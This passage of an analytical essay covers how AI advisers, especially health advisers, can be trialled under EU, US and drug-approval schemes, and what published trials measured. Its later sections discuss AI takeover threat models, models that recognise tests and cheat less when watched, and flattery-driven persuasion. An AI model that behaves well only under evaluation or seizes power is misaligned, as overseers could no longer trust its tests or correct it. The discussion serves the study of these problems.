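- After a serious incident, the organiser reports it and reduces the danger immediately, or else suspends or ends the test.
- The organiser is liable under existing law for any damage the test causes.

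The reversal condition is as hard to apply to advice as the matching right in Article 61. Almost any adviser meets it if only the recommendation must be reversible, but hardly any health adviser does if the consequences must be reversible too. A sensible reading would require the organisers to correct bad advice while the correction can still help, which for chest pain means within minutes.

Participants who withdraw can ask to have their personal data deleted immediately and permanently. This protects their privacy but could distort the results, because people who had a bad experience may be more likely to leave. The organisers should count withdrawals in each arm, and report any serious incident before deleting the data it involves.

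### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the digital omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It kept the limit of six months, extendable by another six, but extended Article 60 to AI in more products, including medical devices. Existing rules on testing these products still apply, so a health service may also need permission under medical device law.

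The omnibus also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in products such as vehicles and aircraft. These tests have the same time limit, but the AI's decisions do not have to be reversible, probably because some actions, such as a car braking, cannot be undone.

The EU limits how long a test can run more strictly than how long a released system can stay in use. Certificates from independent bodies, which some high-risk systems need, can last four or five years, depending on the type of system, and are renewable. Most of the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A listed system that reaches the market before December 2027 will have to meet them only if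 someone substantially modifies it afterwards, except that systems meant for public authorities have a later deadline. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the omnibus's changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only given itself more time.

### Is six months long enough?

Six months is long enough to answer most of the questions the health service might ask, but not the most ambitious one. The table is based on the assumption that all 10,000 requests a month enter the trial.

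| What the service wants to know | Requests needed in total | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the good or the bad version? | 3,000 | 9 days |
| Does the adviser triple serious harms? | 15,600 | 1.6 months |
| Is it at most 5 harms per 10,000 worse than the status quo? | 23,600 | 2.4 months |
| Does it halve serious harms? | 94,000 | 9.4 months |

In six months the service could enrol only 30,000 requests in each arm of the largest trial. If the adviser halved serious harms, the chance of detecting this would fall from 80% to about 61%. For a six-month trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction, the adviser would have to cut serious harms by about 60%.

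Twelve months is long enough to enter 94,000 requests into the trial if everyone takes part. But people must be free to refuse, and the trial will fall short if more than about 22% of requests come from people who refuse. If the limit also has to include two months for following patients and collecting records, 94% of requests would have to enter the trial.

The figures also assume independent requests. If clustering doubled the number needed, the trial would take almost 19 months.

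The service could cut enrolment to 4.7 months by running the trial with another health service of the same size, but they would expose just as many people and have less time to notice a problem. A joint trial in two EU countries would need approval in both. Any trial shorter than a year also misses part of the seasonal pattern of illness, so one that ran from April to September would include few cases of winter flu.

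Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by limiting the number of people exposed as well as the number of months. A small, closely supervised trial could then run for longer than a large one. Article 60 doesn't cap the number of people, but an authority can already ask for a cap because the article requires a plan that describes the test's population and duration.

### Sandboxes under Article 57

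A regulatory sandbox is more flexible. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, a company and an authority agree on a plan to develop and test a new system "for a limited time", with no fixed number of months. The plan can include tests on real people. A sandbox may therefore suit the larger trial better than Article 60 does, if the authority agrees to a longer period.

Companies that follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith don't face administrative fines for breaking the Act, but they remain liable for damage to third parties. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports criticism that this liability could deter developers from joining. But the liability is also one of the few protections for people injured by the test, and a developer unwilling to pay for those injuries is asking participants to pay instead.

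When a company leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results. Other authorities must take the report "positively into account" when they assess the product, but the public can see the report only if both the company and the authority agree. Companies are more likely to agree to publish good results than bad ones. The authority must still publish an annual report or a summary of it, including incidents and lessons learned.

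Few of these sandboxes exist. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) described Denmark's as operational in May 2025. But *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament research note by Marcelin, cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had one running. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had announced plans and 16 had announced none. The two sources may have used different definitions.

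In May 2026, The Regulatory Review still counted only one AI sandbox running in the EU. The Spanish government's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) then announced that Spain's first sandbox had ended, though a bill would allow more. By that count, none were left running unless another country had since opened one. The EU's omnibus gave member states until 2 August 2027 to set one up, a year longer than before.

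Spain's sandbox hosted 12 high-risk systems and led to technical guides on complying with the Act. Germany has worked through medical AI cases in a simulated sandbox. An EU project offered companies tests in real or simulated environments for up to 90 cases between October 2025 and June 2026, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. This work helps companies understand the law, but a system can comply with every requirement and still give advice that people misunderstand.

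On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed common principles for sandboxes in all industries. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that these include conditions for taking part, a strategy for bringing the product to market afterwards, and procedures for suspending or ending harmful experiments. Although the principles are not binding, Divissenko, in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026), sees the original proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

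### Waivers in the United States

American schemes usually put the time limit on a waiver, which exempts a company from certain rules. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan supports creating sandboxes across the country, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

| Scheme | First period | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI law of 2024 | 12 months | One, of up to 12 months |
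| Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026 | Up to 36 months | For good cause, with no stated maximum |
| SANDBOX Act, a proposed federal law | Two years | Renewals, up to about ten years in total |

Utah's AI office negotiates an agreement with each company, which can reduce fines or give the company time to correct a violation before the state penalises it. A twelve-month limit suits a product that changes quickly. It also gives critics a date by which the state must decide again, as it has with Doctronic.

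Texas cannot punish a participant for breaking a waived rule during the test, but participants must report quarterly on the system's performance and how they are reducing its risks. A 36-month waiver would be long enough to run the larger trial of the health service's adviser almost four times. If the service gave every caller the bad version for all 36 months, it would cause 720 additional serious harms. A long waiver therefore needs a stopping rule even more than a short one does.

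Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. It would let companies ask the White House's science and technology office to have federal rules waived or modified. The office would also recommend to Congress which of those rules to change permanently or repeal. Congress could then use evidence from the waivers to remove rules that achieve nothing. But if companies with waivers report few harms, the rule may have been unnecessary, or nobody may have been recording the harms.

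### What happened with accelerated drug approval

Medicine provides the best evidence on whether provisional permission leads to proof. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate outcome, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails, but the approval has no end date.

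*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) looked at 46 approved uses of cancer drugs that had been on the market for more than five years.

| Outcome after more than five years | Number of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |
| Confirmatory trial showed longer life or better quality of life | 20 | 43% |

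Most of the provisional approvals therefore led to a decision, but in fewer than half of cases, a trial had confirmed that patients lived longer or better. At least nine uses gained regular approval without such evidence, often because the drug had improved another surrogate outcome. Conversion to regular approval is therefore not a reliable sign that a drug helps people live longer or better. The 26 uses without confirmed benefit may still have value, since some trials were unfinished and delaying a tumour's growth may matter to patients.

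Confirmatory trials are often late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 drug applications with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of these were past their original completion date. Companies can sell the drug while the trial runs, so they gain little by finishing quickly. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial that might not give them a drug their doctor could prescribe.

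Withdrawing a drug can be slow even after a trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial with about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. A law passed in December 2022 made withdrawal faster and let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug.

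An end date might not have solved this. The EU's version, conditional authorisation, lasts only a year at a time. In *Conditional marketing authorisation* (2017), the European Medicines Agency reviewed the scheme's first ten years, when 30 medicines received this authorisation. Eleven had moved to a standard authorisation, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. Regulators had not revoked any. The medicines may all have deserved to stay on the market, but annual renewal doesn't guarantee a quick final decision.

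Slow confirmation is a bigger problem with AI advisers, because a trial that takes three or four years would probably end up testing a model that nobody uses any more. But a health service can randomly assign callers and collect thousands of cases in weeks, which is rarely possible with a cancer drug. The service should start the confirmatory trial before releasing the adviser generally, and agree which result would end the permission.

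### What evaluations of financial sandboxes found

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, for companies testing new financial products. The Future of Life Institute reports that the sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40%, and that companies that successfully completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.

The investment figure probably exaggerates the sandbox's effect, because the FCA chose promising companies and the comparison includes only those that succeeded. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) compared companies that entered with others that had not. Entering was associated with raising 15% more capital and with a 50% higher probability of raising any. These benefits are still substantial and suggest that investors value a regulator's involvement.

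The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) says that about 90% of the companies that completed testing in the first group were going on to a wider launch. This could be because the FCA picked good products and helped to improve them, or because a short test rarely stops a product, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

Investment, speed and launches are reasonable measures of whether a sandbox helps companies, but they don't show whether customers lost money. The Regulatory Review notes the criticism that a sandbox can make products seem legitimate without dealing with wider risks. Marcelin cites a World Bank warning that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

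The principles that EU member states agreed in December encourage joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes. For AI advice, that guidance should require authorities to count serious harms among users and among comparable people who didn't use the product, and to keep counting after the company leaves the sandbox.

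## What trials of AI advice have measured and found

Several research teams have completed trials in which people could act on AI advice. None of these trials was large enough to show whether the advice changes the rate of serious harm. They measured other outcomes, such as whether people followed the advice, liked it or got fewer prescriptions. What we can conclude from a trial depends heavily on which outcomes it measured and on the comparison group.

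### Following advice and benefiting from it

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran one of the largest trials of personal advice, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK, who each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported on their well-being and whether they had followed the advice.

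About 75% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said so. The rough calculation from the NOHARM benchmark gave a lower estimate of 1.5 serious harms per 10,000 requests, assuming that half of people follow bad advice. If three-quarters do, the estimate rises to about 2.2. But the figures for following advice are self-reported, and some people may simply say yes when a researcher asks. In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

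The advice did not improve well-being in the long run. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

People who followed the advice felt better afterwards than people who didn't, but the same gap appeared in the hobby group, so it does not show that the advice works when people act on it. Participants chose whether to follow the advice, and those who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow it and to feel better anyway. Luettgau and colleagues randomised whether the chatbot had personal information about the user. Giving the chatbot this information raised the share who followed the advice from 74% to 78% and slightly improved later well-being, though not above the level of the hobby group.

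In every group, about 6-8% of people became clearly more depressed or anxious by the follow-up. Without the hobby group as a control, readers might have wrongly blamed the advice. But everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it can't show whether doing so is better or worse than talking to a friend or to nobody.

The trial is also weak evidence that ordinary chatbots are safe, because the researchers added a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one such reply. Participants were members of the general public who each had a single conversation, so the trial provides little evidence about months of use by someone in crisis.

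### Intention-to-treat analysis

Comparing people who use an AI adviser with people who don't is misleading for the same reason as comparing people who follow its advice with people who don't. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by comparing everyone assigned to get the adviser with everyone assigned to the other group, whether or not they used it. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, and including everyone in the analysis preserves that similarity.

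*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. For a month in 2025, patients who booked online with certain doctors had an even chance of getting a link to the chatbot, which discussed their symptoms before the appointment. The main analysis covers 11,666 visits.

The chatbot recommended tests more readily than medicines. When it mentioned antibiotics, it recommended them without a warning only 8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for tests. The doctors' decisions shifted the same way. Offering patients the chatbot cut the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a little under 90%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from a little over 20%.

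These are intention-to-treat results, and patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had a link. The effect on those who did use it must have been larger. For every 1,000 visits with a link:

- Patients use the chatbot before 171 visits and ignore it before the other 829.
- Doctors prescribe something at 46 fewer visits than they would have without the link.
- If the link makes no difference to patients who ignore it, all 46 of those visits must be among the 171.
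- Using the chatbot therefore cuts the chance of a prescription by 46 / 171, or about 27 percentage points.

The same calculation for tests gives 27 / 171, an increase of about 16 points.

The 4.6 figure estimates what would happen if a hospital sent every patient a link. The 27 figure is the effect of the chatbot itself, but only on patients who choose to use it. Those patients were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, so the effect on an elderly farmer who had to use it might be different.

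A trial can also miss a dangerous adviser if few people use it. Suppose the health service in the running example offers its adviser for 3,000 requests, but people use it for only 17.1% of them and ring the nurse line for the rest. The bad version still triples the rate of serious harm when people use it, but the rate across all requests rises only from 10 to about 13.4 per 10,000. If the pass mark is at most four serious harms, the bad version would pass about 62% of the time, compared with 5.5% if people used it for every request. The service should therefore count only the requests that people put to the adviser, and keep the trial open until there are 3,000 of those.

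Benefits also become harder to detect. An intention-to-treat comparison would need about 2 million requests in each arm, instead of 47,000, to show that the good version halves serious harms among its users.

### When people drop out of the analysis

Google's study of a chatbot that helps patients prepare for a doctor's appointment shows that a large trial can shrink quickly. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 5,960 US adults to one of three chatbots in the Google Health app, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had minimal instructions. The other two took users through a series of steps that covered topics such as what to expect and what to ask, and differed mainly in the length of their replies.

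| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Assigned to a chatbot | 5,960 people |
| Started using it | 1,656 people |
| Included in the main analysis | 802 people, with 866 conversations |
| Survey straight afterwards | 460 conversations |
| Survey 14 days later | 95 conversations |
| Had seen a clinician by then | 59 of those 95 |

In the first survey, 74% of people who used a guided chatbot felt prepared for their appointment, compared with 57% of people who used a basic one. Tan and colleagues call their analysis "modified intention-to-treat" because it includes only people who had a relevant conversation about health.

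Leaving out the people who never started probably introduced little bias, since they had not seen which chatbot they would get. Leaving out conversations afterwards is more likely to bias the results, because the chatbot can influence whether a conversation turns to health. The researchers kept 46% of the conversations with the guided chatbots and 37% of those with the basic one. Of the conversations they kept, 35% of those with the guided chatbots were about seeing a specialist, compared with 23% of those with the basic one. People who used the guided chatbots still felt more prepared after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but no adjustment can recover the views of people who didn't answer the survey.

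The study provides fairly good evidence that guidance makes a chatbot more useful. But because every group used a chatbot, it provides no evidence that either the guided or the basic one is better than writing a list of questions on paper. The later survey might have shown whether the appointments went better, but only 13 people in the basic group had seen a clinician by then.

### Satisfaction is a different outcome from good care

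Independent clinicians also rated 272 of the conversations in Google's study. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the clinicians' ratings and how users felt about the same conversations. A health service would therefore need to ask clinicians about the clinical quality of the advice and users about whether it helped them feel ready.

In the Sichuan trial, satisfaction may have fallen while care improved. Of the patients who had been offered the chatbot, 83% were very satisfied with their visit, compared with about 86% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. There was a clearer difference in the share who intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, which was 84.5% among patients offered the chatbot and 90% among the others. Of the patients who used the chatbot and answered the survey, 84% called it very helpful. They may have arrived with higher expectations,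 which a nine-minute appointment did not meet.

Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the response rate was lower among those with a link. The hospital's records, which don't depend on who answered, showed no clear change in whether patients bought their medicines or had their tests.

Chinese doctors are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary. Patients with a link were also slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, though this result was only marginally significant. If most of the missing prescriptions were unnecessary, patients got better care, even though they were slightly less satisfied with it. But Chen and colleagues did not measure health directly, and they accept that some patients may have gone without medicine they needed.

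People can also strongly prefer an adviser that has no clear effect on what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without any discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

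Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It was also more sycophantic and endorsed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant.

AI advice could still affect donations. With only about 140 people making the decision in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about £10, a third of the average donation, to an increase of about £1, compared with no advice. The comparison with humans was also imperfect, because only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they had.

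### Agreement with experts

Many trials of medical AI use expert opinion as a surrogate outcome because reviewers can mark thousands of decisions in weeks, whereas hospital admissions are rare and take time to appear. An AI tool may improve the surrogate without improving patients' health.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI advice more thoroughly than most. Its tool, AI Consult, advises clinicians rather than patients. It reads their notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal, and they have to look at a red one before they continue. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits and compared clinicians who had the tool with those who did not. Doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool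 made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The evidence from patients' own reports was less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

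Korom and colleagues also had language models grade the visits, and the measured benefit was larger than under the doctors' grading. Treatment errors were 22% lower by GPT-4.1's grading, for example, and 13% lower by the doctors'. Replacing the doctors with an AI grader to save money would therefore have made the reported benefit larger.

Such reviews can mislead because the reviewers see only what the clinician wrote down. If a tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, their care may look better than it is. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, designed a trial at two clinics in Nigeria that could detect this. A health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan and then revised it after getting feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient independently and later rated both versions of the plan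 without knowing which was which.

The health workers found the feedback helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the detection of malaria, anaemia or urinary infections.

The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

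The Nigerian design was also very safe, because the doctor decided all treatment and neither version of the health worker's plan affected it. The health service could copy this design at moderate cost by having a doctor examine some of the callers whose cases it uses for silent running.

### A trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports a later trial at Penda that measured what happened to patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days. A treatment failure meant that the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

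Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the AI group had 23% lower odds of failure. The adjustment mattered because the clinics' patients were unevenly split between the groups. One clinic, for example, provided 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. Neither difference in failure was statistically significant. The adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients in the AI group, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

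This null result makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. The organisers had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

Limited use may also have weakened the effect. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. Use was similarly limited in the first month of the earlier study, until managers began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. The later trial added no such incentives, so it tested the effect a clinic should expect if it installs the software and does nothing else to encourage clinicians to use it.

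As in the two earlier studies, experts who read the notes saw improvements, including better diagnoses and treatment plans. None of the three studies showed a clear benefit in the measures closer to the patient. Expert ratings still give a useful early warning, since a tool that makes plans look worse is unlikely to help anyone. But the health service should not let its adviser pass a trial just because doctors agree with it.

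Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe, and reviewers linked none of the hospital admissions or deaths to it. But only 31 patients in the main analysis were admitted to hospital or died, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group. The researchers acknowledge that this is not evidence of equal safety, and that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

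Publicity about the trial put more weight on the surrogate. One of the research centres involved announced the results under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), although the text added that short-term patient outcomes had not changed significantly. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a Penda clinician credits the tool with helping her notice an infant's heart defect. She may well be right, since a tool can help a few patients a great deal without visibly changing the average. But a single success doesn't show how often the tool helps or misleads.

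### Averages can hide people who were harmed

An average effect of zero can also mean that a tool helps some people and harms others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a trial in which small business owners in Kenya got advice from an assistant based on GPT-4. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

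The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference in their results seems to have come from which suggestions they chose to act on. Experts grading the assistant's answers would therefore have been unlikely to predict that the advice would hurt the weaker businesses.

Subgroup results need caution because organisers who check enough subgroups will find a difference somewhere by chance. If they test 20 subgroups at the 5% level and the AI advice affects nobody, they should expect one false finding on average. They can reduce this problem by naming a few subgroups before the trial, such as people over 80 and people who don't speak the main language well.

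### One model and one population

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. The AI Security Institute tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. The Penda patient-outcome trial used one from May 2025, and its results appeared more than a year later.

Researchers can check with little effort whether part of a trial's result is likely to hold for other chatbots. Chen and colleagues sent their patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six recommended tests without a warning at least 92% of the time, so the rise in testing might well occur with other chatbots. For medicines the figure ranged from 10% to 56%, so the fall in prescriptions could be much smaller with some of them.

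Replaying opening messages has limits because advice changes over a conversation. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to split the £97, it allocated all of it to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with participants, its suggested donation averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers'.

A trial's results depend as much on the people and place as on the model. The patients in Sichuan were mostly rural and probably had little experience of AI, while the volunteers in Google's study already used a health app. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, so the tool may have had less to improve there than it would elsewhere. In all the Penda and Nigerian studies, the AI's advice reached patients only through a trained health worker. The health service's callers would have to judge the advice themselves, as participants did in the Oxford role-play study, so even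 a clearly positive result from Nairobi would not show that the service's adviser was safe.

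## Advice and harms that a live trial cannot test

More participants and better outcome measures would fix most of the weaknesses in these trials, but some limits would remain. A trial cannot test for a harm too severe to allow even once. Its results may not apply to everyday use if the system behaves differently during a test. It also cannot show whether advice was good if nobody learns the outcome, or what happens when a whole country consults the same adviser for twenty years.

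### Harms that nobody can risk once

The health service's stopping rule ends the trial at the fifth serious harm. The rule makes sense because the service will survive five serious harms and can then switch the adviser off. But an adviser could in principle do much greater damage. Suppose a government asks a very capable AI how to design the next generation of AI systems, and engineers build what it recommends. If the new systems can take control away from people, people may be unable to correct the mistake.

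In an essay about giving AI systems safe motivations, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that nobody can test such a system both safely and directly. The argument runs as follows:

- Relying on an AI's motivations means giving it real opportunities to seize power and trusting it to turn them down.
- A direct test of whether it turns them down must include a real opportunity.
- If the AI fails that test, people may lose control for good and can't try again.
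- A safe test has to leave out the real opportunity, so it shows only how the AI behaves without one.

The rule of three, which estimates the highest plausible rate of a harm that never occurred in n cases, doesn't help here because n should include only cases in which the harm could have happened. If an AI answers 3,000 requests and none of them gives it a chance to seize power, n is zero for that danger, and the record puts no upper limit on how often the AI would take such a chance.

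Safe tests also become scarcer as AI improves. Carlsmith points out that a system that is good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at any length. Expert grading would then no longer be safe, because the experts have to read the answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers have to make an AI safe before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, and it must still behave well once it has that power. They compare this to choosing a dictator by first making a colleague the mock dictator of a town. The colleague may behave well there because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his behaviour reveals little about what he would do with a real army.

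In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem. Lear's daughters flattered him while he was deciding how to divide his kingdom and showed their contempt once they had it. Karnofsky wishes AI safety were more like car safety, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of a real one, and the worst case tends to be a few accidents followed by a recall.

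All these writers assume that an AI might develop aims its developers did not intend. Someone who thinks this very unlikely will worry less but, for the reasons Carlsmith gives, can't cite a live trial as evidence for that view.

### Learning from safe cases

People often trust one another without a direct test. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Engineers landed people on the Moon on the first attempt. In both cases, evidence from safe situations applies to dangerous ones because people understand fairly well why the friend and the spacecraft behave as they do.

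Carlsmith suggests studying how an AI's behaviour carries over from one safe situation to another. In one of his examples, developers can't test an AI with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, but need to know that the first time it meets one of these fans, it won't press a tempting button that would give it more computing power. They can train it to leave the button alone, keep fans of several other teams out of the training, and then test it with them. If it ignores the button every time, and isn't trying to mislead anyone, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

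A real chance to seize power may be unlike anything in the tests, whereas Dolphins fans are much like other fans. Carlsmith accepts this and remains quite concerned. He thinks better tools for seeing how an AI reasons internally would help, and that AI systems could do much of the research.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. They agree that researchers could simulate an opportunity to seize power and observe the AI's internal state, but any conclusion about a real opportunity would depend on an untested theory of how the AI's mind works. They compare this to Newton's physics, which predicted motion very well at everyday speeds and in most of the solar system but fails near the speed of light. Before Einstein, the only signs of this failure were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. They conclude that researchers should not rush to make AI more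 powerful.

Both sides think safety depends on a theory good enough to predict behaviour in untested situations. They disagree about whether researchers are likely to have one in time. The record of new theories when first applied in unfamiliar conditions is a reason for caution, especially since failure would be permanent.

An ethics committee can ask what the worst outcome of a trial would be, and whether stopping the trial after that outcome would still help. Stopping would help in a trial of the symptom adviser, because the number of callers limits the damage. If stopping would not help, even a small live trial is the wrong method. The organisers could instead limit what people do with the advice, for example by forbidding engineers to build any design they can't explain without the AI's help.

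### Models that recognise a test

A safe test can mislead if the system behaves differently during the test than in ordinary use. Karnofsky gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed engines to activate their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. An AI model could also behave differently when tested, without anyone programming it to, because tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as an unusually tidy story.

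Current models can recognise many tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and all 12 models told the two apart much better than chance. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they then behave differently.

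The evidence on behaviour is mixed. OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what people usually fear. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right.

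Another recent result is closer to the Volkswagen case. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less on a task when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of behaviour, while the previous version's behaviour hardly changed. Peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days and calls the findings very tentative.

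Developers don't yet report enough to establish how awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often this awareness shaped its model's choices, but says little about whether it made the model behave better or worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

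Live trials make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested, because the patients and their symptoms are real. But instructions that mention a study, or a supervising doctor who joins the conversation, may still reveal the test. The health service has to tell patients about the trial, but it can leave it out of the adviser's instructions. After the adviser is released, doctors could grade a mixture of conversations from before and after the release without knowing which are which. If the later ones are worse, the trial made the advice look better than it is in ordinary use.

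Offline tests can also become more realistic. In OpenAI's deployment simulation method, a new model continues real conversations that users had with an earlier one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method gives useful estimates of how often a model will misbehave after release. In these simulations, the model's awareness of being tested was also much closer to its level in real use than it was in traditional tests.

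OpenAI acknowledges that the method covers only risks that are common enough to appear in current use. It would therefore work well for finding out whether a new adviser forgets to ask about chest pain, but poorly for finding out what an AI would do with its first real chance to seize power. Carlsmith doubts that researchers can rely on fake opportunities to test this, because a system cleverer than they are could wait for one that is clearly real. If it behaved well whenever it was in doubt, it could pass every test without recognising any of them.

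### Advice that people cannot judge

Patients can't judge most of the drugs they take, and they don't need to, because researchers test the drugs by counting how many people recover. Researchers can't test advice this way if its results take decades to appear or if nobody agrees on what a good result would be. People then have to judge the advice itself, even though the adviser may know far more than they do.

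Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people learn whom to trust. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, which was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

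When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no evidence that people trusted the accurate AI more. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

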